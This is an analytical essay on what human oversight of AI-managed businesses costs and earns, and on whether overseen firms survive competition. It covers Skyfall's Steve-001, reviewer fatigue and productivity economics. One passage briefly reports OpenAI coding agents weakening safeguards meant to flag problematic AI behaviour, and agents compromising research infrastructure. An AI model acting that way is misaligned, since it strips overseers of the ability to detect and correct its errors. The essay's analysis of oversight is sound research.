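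In July 2026 Skyfall announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, hand it to an AI system, and try to double its revenue within six months. On November 9 it introduced the system, Steve-001, a network of AI agents that was already running three digital businesses Skyfall had bought. These businesses are a better test of automated management than a café because the work isn't physical.

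According to Skyfall AI, Steve builds a model of the business in code, linking customers, product use, revenue and costs. Steve then simulates possible actions, such as two advertising campaigns, and forecasts the result of each. After acting, it compares the actual result with the forecast and revises the model. It can also rewrite its own instructions and code. During a website update, for instance, a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing the same job back to each other, and one of them lacked the access to do it. Steve changed its setup so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

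A separate program, the policy engine, checks each action against rules that the owner has set and others that the system has learned. It lets the action run, runs it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it, depending on the kind of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. A person still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions, so these are human-overseen firms with very few people, although Skyfall says it runs them "autonomously." They could become fully automated without any single major decision, since an owner who is tired of approving refunds can raise the limit to $300.

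Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports results supplied by Skyfall. One business's monthly revenue rose by 127.7 percent, while another's was 3 percent below its level at purchase. Steve had been running the third for only a week.

The 127.7 percent growth is the best result so far for an AI-run business and exceeds the target Skyfall set in July, but Steve may not have caused all of it. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter and says only that Steve had run the business for "over two months," so part of the rise may have come earlier. The new owner also had money and, by its own count in July, a team of 25 researchers, and the business might have grown under any attentive buyer. Revenue can also grow while profit falls, for example if advertising costs more than the new customers bring in.

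The weaker result is just as hard to interpret. Revenue at that business had been falling for five years, and Skyfall reports that it has now stabilized. But Skyfall has not published the earlier rate of decline, so a 3 percent shortfall could mean that Steve stopped the decline or that it continued. A business shrinking by 20 percent a year, for example, would lose about 3.7 percent in two months if nothing changed.

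### What a fair comparison would need

None of these trials included a comparable business run by a person. In Stockholm, for example, nobody opened a second café on the same street with the same budget and a human manager, so it is unknown how much a human manager would have sold there. The companies that built or deployed the systems also supplied many of the figures.

A direct test of the claim would compare firms using the same AI system, some with human review and some without. Comparing an AI with a matched human manager would answer a slightly different question. Steve's policy engine shows how simple it could be to remove review. An investor could buy forty similar online businesses and, in twenty chosen at random, change every rule that requires approval to one that lets the action run. The other twenty would keep their reviewers. Outside accountants would then compare profits after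 deducting reviewers' pay, token costs, losses from mistakes, and the cost of engineers' time spent on repairs. The investor would have to choose these measures in advance and publish the results for all forty businesses, including any that closed.

The trial would also have to last long enough for rare disasters to occur, because reviewers are there largely to prevent them. If unreviewed decisions ruined one business in twenty each year, a group of twenty unreviewed businesses would have about a 60 percent chance of getting through six months with none ruined. The investor would have to run the trial for almost three years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one ruined. AI systems will change greatly in that time, so both groups should receive each new model on the same day to keep those changes from distorting the measured effect of review.

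Profits in separate markets would still not show whether one kind of firm drives out the other. Testing that would require both kinds to sell the same product to the same buyers, so that a cheaper or faster firm could take its rival's customers.

Nobody has announced a trial like this, but more businesses are becoming available for one. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more startups, which would give it eight. In September Andon Labs began offering Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to outsiders as a research preview, partly to enable many more real-world experiments. Simulations could add thousands of useful runs at little cost, with and without a person approving the AI's actions, but only if their designers include some customers who behave like the reporters in the newsroom.

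## What human oversight costs a firm and what it earns

Estimates of what oversight costs must rely on arithmetic and on studies of people checking machines' work until someone compares matched firms with and without human review. A firm that keeps people in charge has to pay reviewers, loses business through delay, and loses money whenever a reviewer rejects a correct machine decision. Rejecting a discount may lose a customer, and rejecting a supplier may mean paying more for parts.

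### Why delay matters more as machines get faster

Suppose an AI system takes 8 hours to prepare a bid for a construction job and a person takes 2 hours to review it. The overseen firm needs 10 hours and its fully automated rival needs 8, so the overseen firm takes 1.25 times as long. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the review still takes 2 hours, the times fall to 2.8 and 0.8 hours, and the overseen firm takes 3.5 times as long. The ratio of the two times is 1 + r/m, where r is the review time and m is the machine time, so it grows as m shrinks. If software that summarizes each bid then cut the review to 1 hour, the ratio would fall from 3.5 to 2.25.

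The difference is still 2 hours in both cases, however, and a property developer who collects bids for a week will not notice it. The ratio matters more when each decision depends on the result of the last, as when two firms keep adjusting their prices in response to what competitors charge. In 1,000 hours at the old speed, the overseen firm completes 100 rounds and its rival 125. At the new speed, they complete 357 and 1,250. But if both firms have to wait a week after each change to see what customers do, the wait takes up most of every round, and they complete almost the same number.

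Faster machines also require a firm to pay more reviewers. At the old speed, one system working around the clock prepares three bids a day, which take 6 hours to review. At the new speed it prepares thirty, which take 60 hours and require seven to eight full-time reviewers. If the firm keeps only one reviewer, unreviewed bids will pile up. The 2-hour figure also assumes that someone is free when the machine finishes, but a bid completed at six in the evening waits until morning unless the firm pays for a night shift.

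### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing a decision saves the firm money if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss from the error > cost of the review.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors, an error costs $10,000, and a review costs $60. If the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time, each review saves an average of $100, for a net gain of $40. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, it saves an average of only $10, and the firm loses $50 per review. The firm breaks even at an error rate of 1.2 percent.

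As machines become more reliable, review is therefore worthwhile only for larger decisions. With the same reviewer, a firm should check any decision that could cost it more than $6,000 when the error rate is 2 percent, $60,000 when it is 0.2 percent, and $600,000 when it is 0.02 percent. An online shop may never make a decision as large as $600,000, but a construction company makes them every month and could remain human-overseen, because the definition concerns only important decisions.

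The $60 covers only the reviewer's pay. The firm also loses business through delays and wrong rejections. If the reviewer rejects 1 percent of good decisions and each rejection loses $2,000 in profit, that adds about $20 to the cost of every review. If the reviewer rejects 3 percent, it adds almost $59, and the review no longer pays even at a 2 percent error rate.

Wrong rejections also make up a larger share of all rejections as the machine improves. If the machine makes 1,000 decisions with a 2 percent error rate, a reviewer who catches half of the bad decisions and rejects 1 percent of the good ones stops ten bad decisions and about ten good ones. With a 0.2 percent error rate, the same reviewer stops one bad decision and about ten good ones. A manager who saw that most of these rejections were wrong could reasonably conclude that the reviewer was the problem.

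### Rare disasters and other people's losses

An error that happens once in 100,000 decisions can still justify a review if the loss is large enough. If the error would cost $100 million and reviewers catch half of such errors, each review saves $500 on average. But a reviewer who checks 1,000 decisions a year would meet such an error about once a century, so the firm cannot learn from experience that the review is worthwhile.

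The firm may also have little reason to care about most of that loss. A company worth $5 million can lose only $5 million, and the people it harmed or owed money bear the rest. The review that saves $500 overall therefore saves the owners only $25, less than it costs. Outsiders can also bear most of the loss from everyday errors. If they bear $9,000 of a $10,000 loss, the review saves the firm only $10, even when the machine is wrong 2 percent of the time.

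When a firm's mistakes harm other people, lawsuits and insurance premiums can shift some of the losses back to the firm, and some laws require human review. Otherwise, a firm that drops its reviewers can earn more than its rivals partly by leaving other people exposed to its mistakes, so its higher profits would be poor evidence that the reviewers had been useless.

### Approving decisions, watching for exceptions and setting goals

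Few firms would have a person review every decision. Many could instead have software pick out unusual decisions for a person to review, or let people set goals and limits and look only at the results. The table compares these arrangements over 1,000 decisions at the 0.2 percent error rate and the faster machine speed. It assumes that the software flags 5 percent of decisions and that those flagged include 80 percent of the errors.

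| Form of oversight | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every decision | $60,000 | $10,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Reviewing flagged exceptions | $3,000 | $8,000 | 0.9 hours |
| Setting goals and limits | none | none | 0.8 hours |

Reviewing only exceptions prevents most of the losses at a twentieth of the cost of approving every decision, and it leaves the overseen firm only one-eighth slower than its automated rival. On these numbers, a firm can afford this kind of oversight well past the point where approving every decision would ruin it.

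The result depends on the 80 percent, though. An AI system that misreads a contract may also classify it as routine, so nobody checks it. A dishonest supplier would try to find out which orders the software approves without review. People who review only exceptions therefore have less control than people who must approve every decision, even if the average losses are similar.

Having people only set goals costs the firm the least but gives them the least control, because they learn of a bad decision only after the firm has carried it out. The delay matters little for an advertising campaign they can cancel the next day, but a great deal for a ten-year lease. An owner who sets a profit target and reads the annual accounts does not oversee the firm in the sense used here.

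Firms can also combine these methods, as Skyfall's policy engine does by treating small and large refunds differently. At OpenAI, AI agents do much of the research work. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

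The calculations so far use a fixed 50 percent catch rate for the reviewer. In practice, the rate depends on the reviewer's effort, which becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer.

Suppose a firm cannot observe a reviewer's effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final decision turns out to be right. If the machine is almost always right, a reviewer who approves everything unread will nearly always collect the bonus. To make careful reading worthwhile, the firm has to raise the bonus, and the amount it needs rises without limit as the machine's accuracy approaches 100 percent. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, according to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

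Suppose the same reviewer would need $20 to make up for the effort of reading carefully. At a 2 percent error rate, careful reading raises the chance of a correct result by one percentage point, so she will do it only if a correct result earns her a bonus of at least $2,000. At a 0.2 percent error rate, the improvement is a tenth as large, so the bonus must be at least $20,000, twice the loss she is there to prevent. She would earn it on almost every decision, and the firm could not recover the money by cutting her base pay, because that pay would have to be far below zero and few people would accept such a job.

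*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, which is mainly about people who check AI-suggested data labels, proposes a payment scheme that sustains some reviewer effort at a finite cost, however accurate the AI becomes. A firm could get a similar effect by planting known errors. If 5 percent of cases contain a planted error and the reviewer gets $800 for each one she finds, careful reading earns her $20 per case on average, whatever the machine's real error rate. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or she will learn to find only those. Even if the scheme keeps her alert, paying her $20 per review makes no sense if the review prevents only $10 in losses.

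Reviewers may also become less able to catch errors, even if they want to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents wears down the skills needed to oversee them. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than anyone can read them.

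In the longer term, the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues report that Dhanorkar and colleagues observed something similar among experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they were supposed to review, which made even simple faults hard to fix.

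In the example with a 2 percent error rate, review costs more than it saves if the catch rate falls below 30 percent. Mitchell and colleagues argue from many earlier studies and did not measure how far catch rates fall in a working firm, so it is unclear how many firms are near that threshold. They think the decline is partly preventable, and recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments, training in the signs of fatigue, rotation of reviewers, and regular practice at the underlying work. All of these cost money. For example, a firm that has its reviewers spend one day in five doing the job by hand needs a quarter more reviewers.

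### Whether people and machines do better together

A person who checks a machine's decisions can also make them worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI helped on tasks that people did better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the AI was better, as one would expect if people overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

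The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems they tested are now outdated. The pattern may still matter because adding a person worsened performance on tasks where the AI was better than the person, and AI is now better at many more tasks. But most of the experiments measured average performance on a set task, so they do not show what happens when a person looks only at flagged cases, or when the aim is to prevent one catastrophic error in 100,000 decisions.

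Another reason to keep people is that the last few percent of a task can be very expensive to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for and has people do whatever the system cannot. The cost rises steeply at high levels of accuracy, because each further gain takes much more data and computing power.

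In an invented example, a firm spends $100,000 a year on staff for one task. The table shows its total yearly cost for staff and software at different levels of automation. In the last two columns, many firms share the cost of the same system.

| Share of work automated | Yearly cost of the system | One firm alone | 50 firms sharing | 500 firms sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
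| 80% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,200 | $20,020 |
| 95% | $30,000 | $35,000 | $5,600 | $5,060 |
| 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $8,000 | $800 |

A firm on its own should automate 80 percent of the task. Fifty firms sharing a system should automate 95 percent, and five hundred should automate all of it.

Li and colleagues estimated the costs of automating work with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that involve looking at things, across 263 American occupations, and used a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts to find out how accurate the work has to be. For firms building their own systems, automation was worthwhile for only about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. When all firms doing the same task could share a system, the worthwhile share rose sharply, and firms that adopted one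 usually left people only a small part of the work.

The paper concludes that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. That is encouraging for workers but weaker evidence that human oversight will survive, since the people who remain may have no power to reverse the machine's decisions. Cheap AI services that thousands of companies rent are also much closer to the last column of the table than to the first. The cost advantage of partial automation therefore protects people best in specialized work that few other firms do.

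### How uneven the need for people is

OpenAI's own research shows that the need for human help varies widely between tasks within one company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported the company's November estimate that agents working unaided had completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied even more by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

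OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they handed over, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. The figures also measure how often agents needed help, not how often they would make a costly mistake if nobody checked. Someone still had to judge whether an agent had succeeded. A single average for the company would be misleading, because a firm might sensibly stop supervising one kind of work years before another. People could still oversee the firm throughout if the important decisions were among the last it stopped supervising.

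Reviewers are already short of time. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At the bidding example's rate of 2 hours of review for every 8 hours of machine work, each researcher would need more than 11 hours a day to check it all.

Unchecked errors can also spread. On October 6 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. In a separate incident, according to EconoTimes, two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Such a mistake makes later ones less likely to be caught, so the harm goes beyond the immediate damage.

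### A leading AI company slows down

Competition may not punish every delay, since even a company racing to build the most capable AI has accepted one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Four months later, Anthropic slowed down alone despite that pressure.

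On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay was at least six weeks, until January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models.

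People at Anthropic held back profitable machine work because they wanted more control over it, even though, as Amodei wrote, American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." This choice is similar to having a person approve individual machine decisions, although no one did that here. It is evidence against the idea that enough pressure rules out any voluntary delay. OpenAI also lost time that summer when it paused some of its training over safety and security concerns, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, though it had less choice because its agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

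The cost to Anthropic may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. But the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), considered the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just reached a natural break between training runs.

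Anthropic could also afford a delay better than most firms. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in a record share offering less than two weeks earlier. Its shares were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it, although one morning's trading can have many causes. A freight broker with thin margins and no such reserves could not count on its investors to be as patient.

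A fixed wait also takes up a larger share of the time as the work around it speeds up, just as the two-hour review did. Anthropic's researchers would be without the newest frontier model for a tenth of the time if the company trained one every 140 days, and for half the time if it trained one every 28 days, though they could still use the previous one.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that caution also brings a company some benefits. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rival companies became much more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. If rivals then adopt it, the cautious firm is no longer at a disadvantage. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in this account. The benefit also depends on job candidates who can choose between employers and care how those employers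 behave.

Amodei relies partly on other companies imitating Anthropic, but he has also asked Congress to impose a waiting period on every frontier company. He suggests starting at 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors.

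## Why less efficient firms last, and how they change without failing

Few firms have Anthropic's reserves, but almost every industry has firms with unusually high costs, and some of them have lasted for decades. If they can survive rivals with lower costs, perhaps firms that pay for human oversight can too.

### How far apart firms in the same industry are

Economists compare firms by total factor productivity, which is how much output a firm gets from a given combination of labor, equipment and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reported that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. If both paid the same prices for their inputs, the less productive plant would spend nearly twice as much per unit.

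Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios above 5 in China and India, which are not directly comparable with 1.92 because they come from a different measure. *Productivity and Misallocation* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) compares the revenue firms earn from their inputs and reports a ratio of about five in China and India and three in the United States. It also reports that American firms have grown about eightfold by the age of 40, while Indian firms hardly grow at all. Selection works only if profitable firms expand, so this suggests that selection is weak in India.

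An industry can always contain weak plants even if which plants are weak changes over time. According to Syverson, roughly 60 to 80 percent of a plant's productivity advantage or disadvantage carries over from one year to the next. At those rates, between 8 and 33 percent of a gap remains after five years. He also reports that more productive plants are more likely to survive in virtually every country, period and industry that economists have studied. Plants that never catch up, as might happen to an overseen firm, are therefore probably much rarer than the 1.92 ratio suggests.

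Some of the measured spread comes from mistakes in the data. A plant that overstates its sales looks productive, but its reported sales then rise less than they should when it adds workers and machines. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, used this pattern to estimate how much of the spread is real. Their correction cut the estimated potential gains from moving resources to better plants by 60 percent in the United States and 20 percent in India. In a 2017 draft, they noted that about 12 percent of the Indian records gave a plant age inconsistent with the previous year's.

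Other errors make the spread in productivity look too small. The Census Bureau fills in missing answers, mostly with averages, which makes plants look more alike. *Imputation in U.S. manufacturing data and its implications for productivity dispersion* (White, Reiter and Petrin, 2018) found at least one filled-in answer in 79 percent of plant records for 2002 and 73 percent for 2007. *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)* (Rotemberg and White, 2021) compared the bureau's cleaned data with the forms that plants had sent in, and found substantially more spread in the forms. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain. The link between productivity and survival is more secure, because Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2019) found that different measures of productivity are related to survival in similar ways.

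The newest official American figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project*, run to 2021. In that year a plant at the 75th percentile made about 1.7 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 25th, and about 2.6 times as much per hour of work. These ratios are not comparable with Syverson's, because they leave out the top and bottom quarters of plants and use broader industries, such as beverages, which includes wine, soft drinks and ice. The official ratio for all inputs was about 1.6 in 1987, so the spread has not narrowed in more than three decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adds that highly productive plants tend to pay higher wages, which makes the gap in costs smaller than the gap in productivity.

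### What keeps the weaker firms open

Distance protects some inefficient firms from competition. Wet concrete is heavy and hardens quickly, so a builder may have only one or two suppliers close enough to use. In a 2004 study of American concrete plants, Syverson found fewer very inefficient ones in areas where customers were close together and could easily switch suppliers. Distance doesn't protect a supplier of software or accounting if its customers can buy from anywhere.

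Customers also keep buying what they know. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied Americans who moved between states with different favorite grocery brands. In their 2012 paper, the movers' purchases shifted about 60 percent of the way toward those of their new state almost at once, but the rest of the difference took decades to fade. Such habits can keep an established firm in business for a long time, although a purchasing program that compares every offer afresh would not have them.

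Many owners accept low returns because they like running their own business. Barton Hamilton calculated in 2000 that the typical self-employed American man earned 35 percent less after ten years in business than he could have earned as an employee. If an owner could earn $100,000 elsewhere but is content with $65,000, the firm can absorb $35,000 a year in extra costs, whether from inefficiency or from the wages of a part-time reviewer. Family ownership can also lower efficiency directly. Hsieh and Klenow list second-generation managers of family firms as one possible reason that talented people do not end up running companies.

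Good management spreads slowly even when it costs little. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free consulting for large Indian textile plants, which began to track defects, maintain machines regularly and keep their stockrooms in order. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. Many owners had not known about these practices or had doubted that they would be profitable. Better-run firms had not taken over the market, partly because their owners trusted only relatives to manage new plants. The number of available relatives therefore limited how far these firms could grow, a limit that a fully automated firm would not face.

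Governments keep some inefficient firms open by subsidizing or owning them. Hsieh and Klenow cite a study of India in which private telephone companies produced three times as much per worker as state-owned ones, and private retail banks produced more than five times as much per worker as state-owned banks. In China, the gap between state-owned and private firms narrowed after the government closed or sold many of its companies. This protection can be strong, but it lasts only while the government is willing to pay for it.

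A bank sometimes keeps a failing firm in business because calling in the bad loan would force the bank to record a loss. If it instead lends the firm enough to pay the interest, the loan still looks sound. Economists call a company a "zombie firm" if it stays in business even though its profits have for years been too small to cover the interest on its debts. The term became common in research on Japan in the 1990s, where banks supported many such companies.

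Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann of the Bank for International Settlements estimated how common zombie firms are among publicly listed companies in 14 advanced economies. They counted only firms with both low profits and a low market value, to exclude young companies that investors expect to earn large profits later. The share of zombies rose from about 4 percent in the late 1980s to 15 percent in 2017. About a quarter of them eventually left the market, and about 60 percent recovered, though many of those relapsed. So even with lenient creditors, most firms did not remain zombies indefinitely.

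### Why a larger gap is a different matter

A firm that loses money can survive until its reserves run out. Suppose its revenue is 100 a year and its reserves are 50. With costs of 105, it loses 5 a year and lasts ten years. With costs of 200, it loses 100 a year and lasts six months. A market full of firms with small losses is therefore not evidence that a firm with large losses could survive.

The ratio of 1.92 is consistent with this, even though it means that some plants have nearly double the costs of others, because it compares plants with one another, not a plant's costs with its own revenue. A weaker plant may still make a profit if the market price is high enough, and the price stays that high only while the efficient plants are too few or too small to supply everyone. If automated firms can expand quickly, the price will fall. Suppose a firm has annual revenue of 100, costs of 95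 and the same reserves of 50. If the price drops by 30 percent and the firm sells as much as before, it loses 25 a year and closes in two years.

Most of the protections above also work only up to a limited difference in costs. An owner can give up a profit of 5 or 10 on revenue of 100, but cannot cover a loss of 100 every year. A concrete supplier is safe only while its rivals' savings are smaller than the cost of trucking concrete from farther away. Loyal customers may overlook a price difference of 5 percent but are likely to notice one of 50 percent. Slow learning only delays the adoption of a cheaper method, and a larger saving gives people more reason to learn about it. A bank could in principle cover any loss, but if the firm's costs were 200, the bank would have to lend it the equivalent of its full revenue every year.

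Whether the past survival of less efficient firms is relevant therefore depends on how large a disadvantage oversight creates. If people review only exceptions and large decisions, and the reviewers cost 3% of revenue, the gap is well within the range that ordinary firms survive. The gap may fall outside that range if people must approve everything while rivals act in seconds.

### How minimills displaced older steelworks

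Firms with even a modest advantage can displace an industry's established producers. Traditional American steelworks, called integrated mills, make iron from ore in a blast furnace and then turn it into steel. Minimills melt scrap in an electric furnace and can be much smaller. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) traced the effect of minimills on American steel plants from 1963 to 2002.

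Minimills first took over the market for simple products. Their share of hot-rolled bar, which includes the rods that reinforce concrete, rose from 24 percent in 1977 to 40 percent in 1982, 68 percent in 1997 and 81 percent in 2002. Steel sheet was harder to make in an electric furnace, and minimills had only about 15 percent of that market in 1997. By the end of the period they had about half of the whole steel market.

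The shift has continued since then. The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS 2025) estimates that electric furnaces made 72 percent of the country's raw steel in 2024. At the start of 2025, only two companies still ran integrated mills, at eight locations, while 47 companies ran 102 minimills (Tuck 2026, *Iron and Steel*).

Minimills were on average only about 7.5 percent more productive than integrated producers. That difference transformed the industry, even though productivity varied far more across steel plants in general, with a standard deviation of about 30 percent. One likely reason is that investors could build one minimill after another but could not easily copy whatever made one old mill better than another. Minimills also had advantages not reflected in the productivity figure. In 1982, for instance, integrated producers paid almost 20 percent more for fuel and materials, and minimills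 earned a higher return on investment.

Automated management would be even easier to copy than a minimill. If it lowered costs by 7.5 percent, that saving could still harm overseen firms, even though existing differences among firms are much larger. The harm would depend on whether all new firms could get the saving and whether they could expand.

The displacement was slow and uneven, however. Minimills took 25 years to go from a quarter of the bar market to four-fifths. About a third of the steel plants open in 1963 were still open in 2002, and those that made sheet were much more likely to last than those that made bar. By then the surviving integrated mills were as productive as minimills on average, largely because weaker mills had closed. Many had survived because they made sheet, which minimills could not yet make well, so their survival was not proof that the old technology was competitive.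 That protection was already weakening, as minimills' share of sheet had begun to rise substantially after 1997.

A plant could not switch from one technology to the other, so an integrated mill that fell behind had to cut its costs or close. A company, however, could own both kinds of plant. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that about 9 percent of steel companies did, and that these companies made 43 percent of the industry's output. U.S. Steel, which had made its steel in integrated mills for most of its history, completed its purchase of the minimill company Big River Steel in 2021. A list of surviving companies would include U.S. Steel but would not show this change in how it made steel.

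### Staying open by dropping oversight

A firm overseen by people can switch to full automation far more easily than a steelworks can change how it makes steel. It can dismiss its reviewers, or raise the limit below which software acts alone, and keep its buildings, contracts and customers. This is the main objection to treating long-lived inefficient firms as evidence that oversight will last, since a firm could lose its oversight within a year and still survive for another fifty.

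Most of the protections that keep weak firms open do little to stop them from dismissing their human reviewers, because a sheltered firm still gains by doing so. A bank that supports a struggling firm may even insist on the dismissals. Slow learning does help for a while, and so do owners who accept a lower income to keep people in charge.

Imitation will probably be faster for software than it was for stockroom management in Indian textile plants, because vendors advertise software and the savings show up in the accounts. Executives also watch one another. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recount. We can't tell from the cuts whether people still review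 Block's important decisions. But a board that hears such a prediction from a competitor may cut its reviewers before finding out whether they were useful.

Firms that are behind can also automate. In *Automation, Work and Productivity*, Heyman, Norbäck and Persson (2021) modeled leading and lagging firms and found that both become more productive when they automate. In the model, lagging firms even hire more production workers, because lower costs let them sell more. Swedish data on firms and their employees from 1996 to 2015 fit the model's predictions, although the economists had to infer automation from the kinds of jobs in each firm because they could not observe the investments. If AI follows the same pattern, many inefficient firms will adopt it rather than close, and may end up with more staff and less human oversight.

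Shareholders can force reluctant managers to remove human review. Take a company that earns $5 million a year with human review and could earn $8 million without it. If investors pay 12 times yearly earnings for such companies, it is worth $60 million now and would be worth $96 million without review. Shareholders who notice the difference can vote for directors who will dismiss the reviewers. Some shareholders may prefer a company with people in charge, but one who owns a thousandth of the shares would gain $36,000 from the change and has almost no influence on the vote.

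A buyer can reach the same result by purchasing the company. An offer of $75 million would give the current shareholders a 25 percent gain and leave the buyer $21 million ahead after conversion. But if investors think an unsupervised company is more likely to suffer a disaster, and would pay only 7.5 times its earnings, the company would be worth $60 million with or without conversion, and the buyer would have no reason to make the offer. A founder with a majority of the shares can also refuse to sell, but founders retire, and their heirs may sell if they need the money.

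Such purchases are already a common way to change how companies operate. Private equity firms, for example, buy companies to resell them at a profit. In a 2019 study of thousands of American buyouts by these firms, Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found that output per worker rose about 8 percent over two years compared with similar companies. Employment fell 13 percent at companies that had been on the stock market but rose 13 percent at those that had been privately owned. New owners can therefore raise efficiency without always cutting staff. Skyfall has begun to buy small online businesses to put an AI system in charge, though people there still make the critical decisions.

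Conversions could soon outnumber closures. Suppose that each year 5 percent of the firms still overseen by people close and another 20 percent convert. Of 100 overseen firms, 15 would have closed after five years, 61 would have converted and 24 would still be overseen. Official statistics would show that 85 of the original firms had survived.

Automated firms can also go back to human oversight. A company that loses a lot of money through an unreviewed decision may hire reviewers again, and its rivals may do the same. But the company has to survive the loss and find people who still know the work, and there may be few of them after several years without practice. Nobody has measured how often firms convert in either direction, so the rates above are only an illustration. To measure them, researchers would have to ask the same firms every year which decisions a person can still stop.

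### *The AI Layoff Trap*

A board might see all this coming and still not be able to prevent it. Firms are caught in a similar way in the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Its basic version assumes that:

- all firms in the industry are identical and sell at the same price;
- AI does each task as well as a worker does and at lower cost, but every further task is harder to automate;
- wages do not change;
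- workers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products, and owners spend nothing on them;
- displaced workers recover only part of their lost pay;
- every firm can see exactly how layoffs will affect sales.

In the example from the first section, each replacement saves the firm 0.70 of a wage and costs the industry 0.35 of a wage in sales. In an industry of ten firms, that firm bears only a tenth of the loss, so more competition makes the problem worse in the model, although competition usually benefits customers.

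The table continues the example under the assumption that the cost of automating one more task rises from zero for the easiest to a full wage for the hardest. It shows profits and taxes as percentages of a wage.

| Firms in the industry | Work automated | Added profit per original job | Tax per automated job that would correct the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1% | none |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6% | 17.5% |
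| 10 | 66.5% | 1.2% | 31.5% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 35% |

With very many firms, automation adds nothing to profits, because the fall in sales cancels the saving. Workers' total pay falls by 49 percent, compared with about 25 percent under a monopolist. If the lost sales per job were larger than the saving, and every task were equally easy to automate, all the firms would automate everything and earn less than if none had. Holding back alone would not help a firm, because it would still lose sales from its rivals' layoffs and would not have their lower costs.

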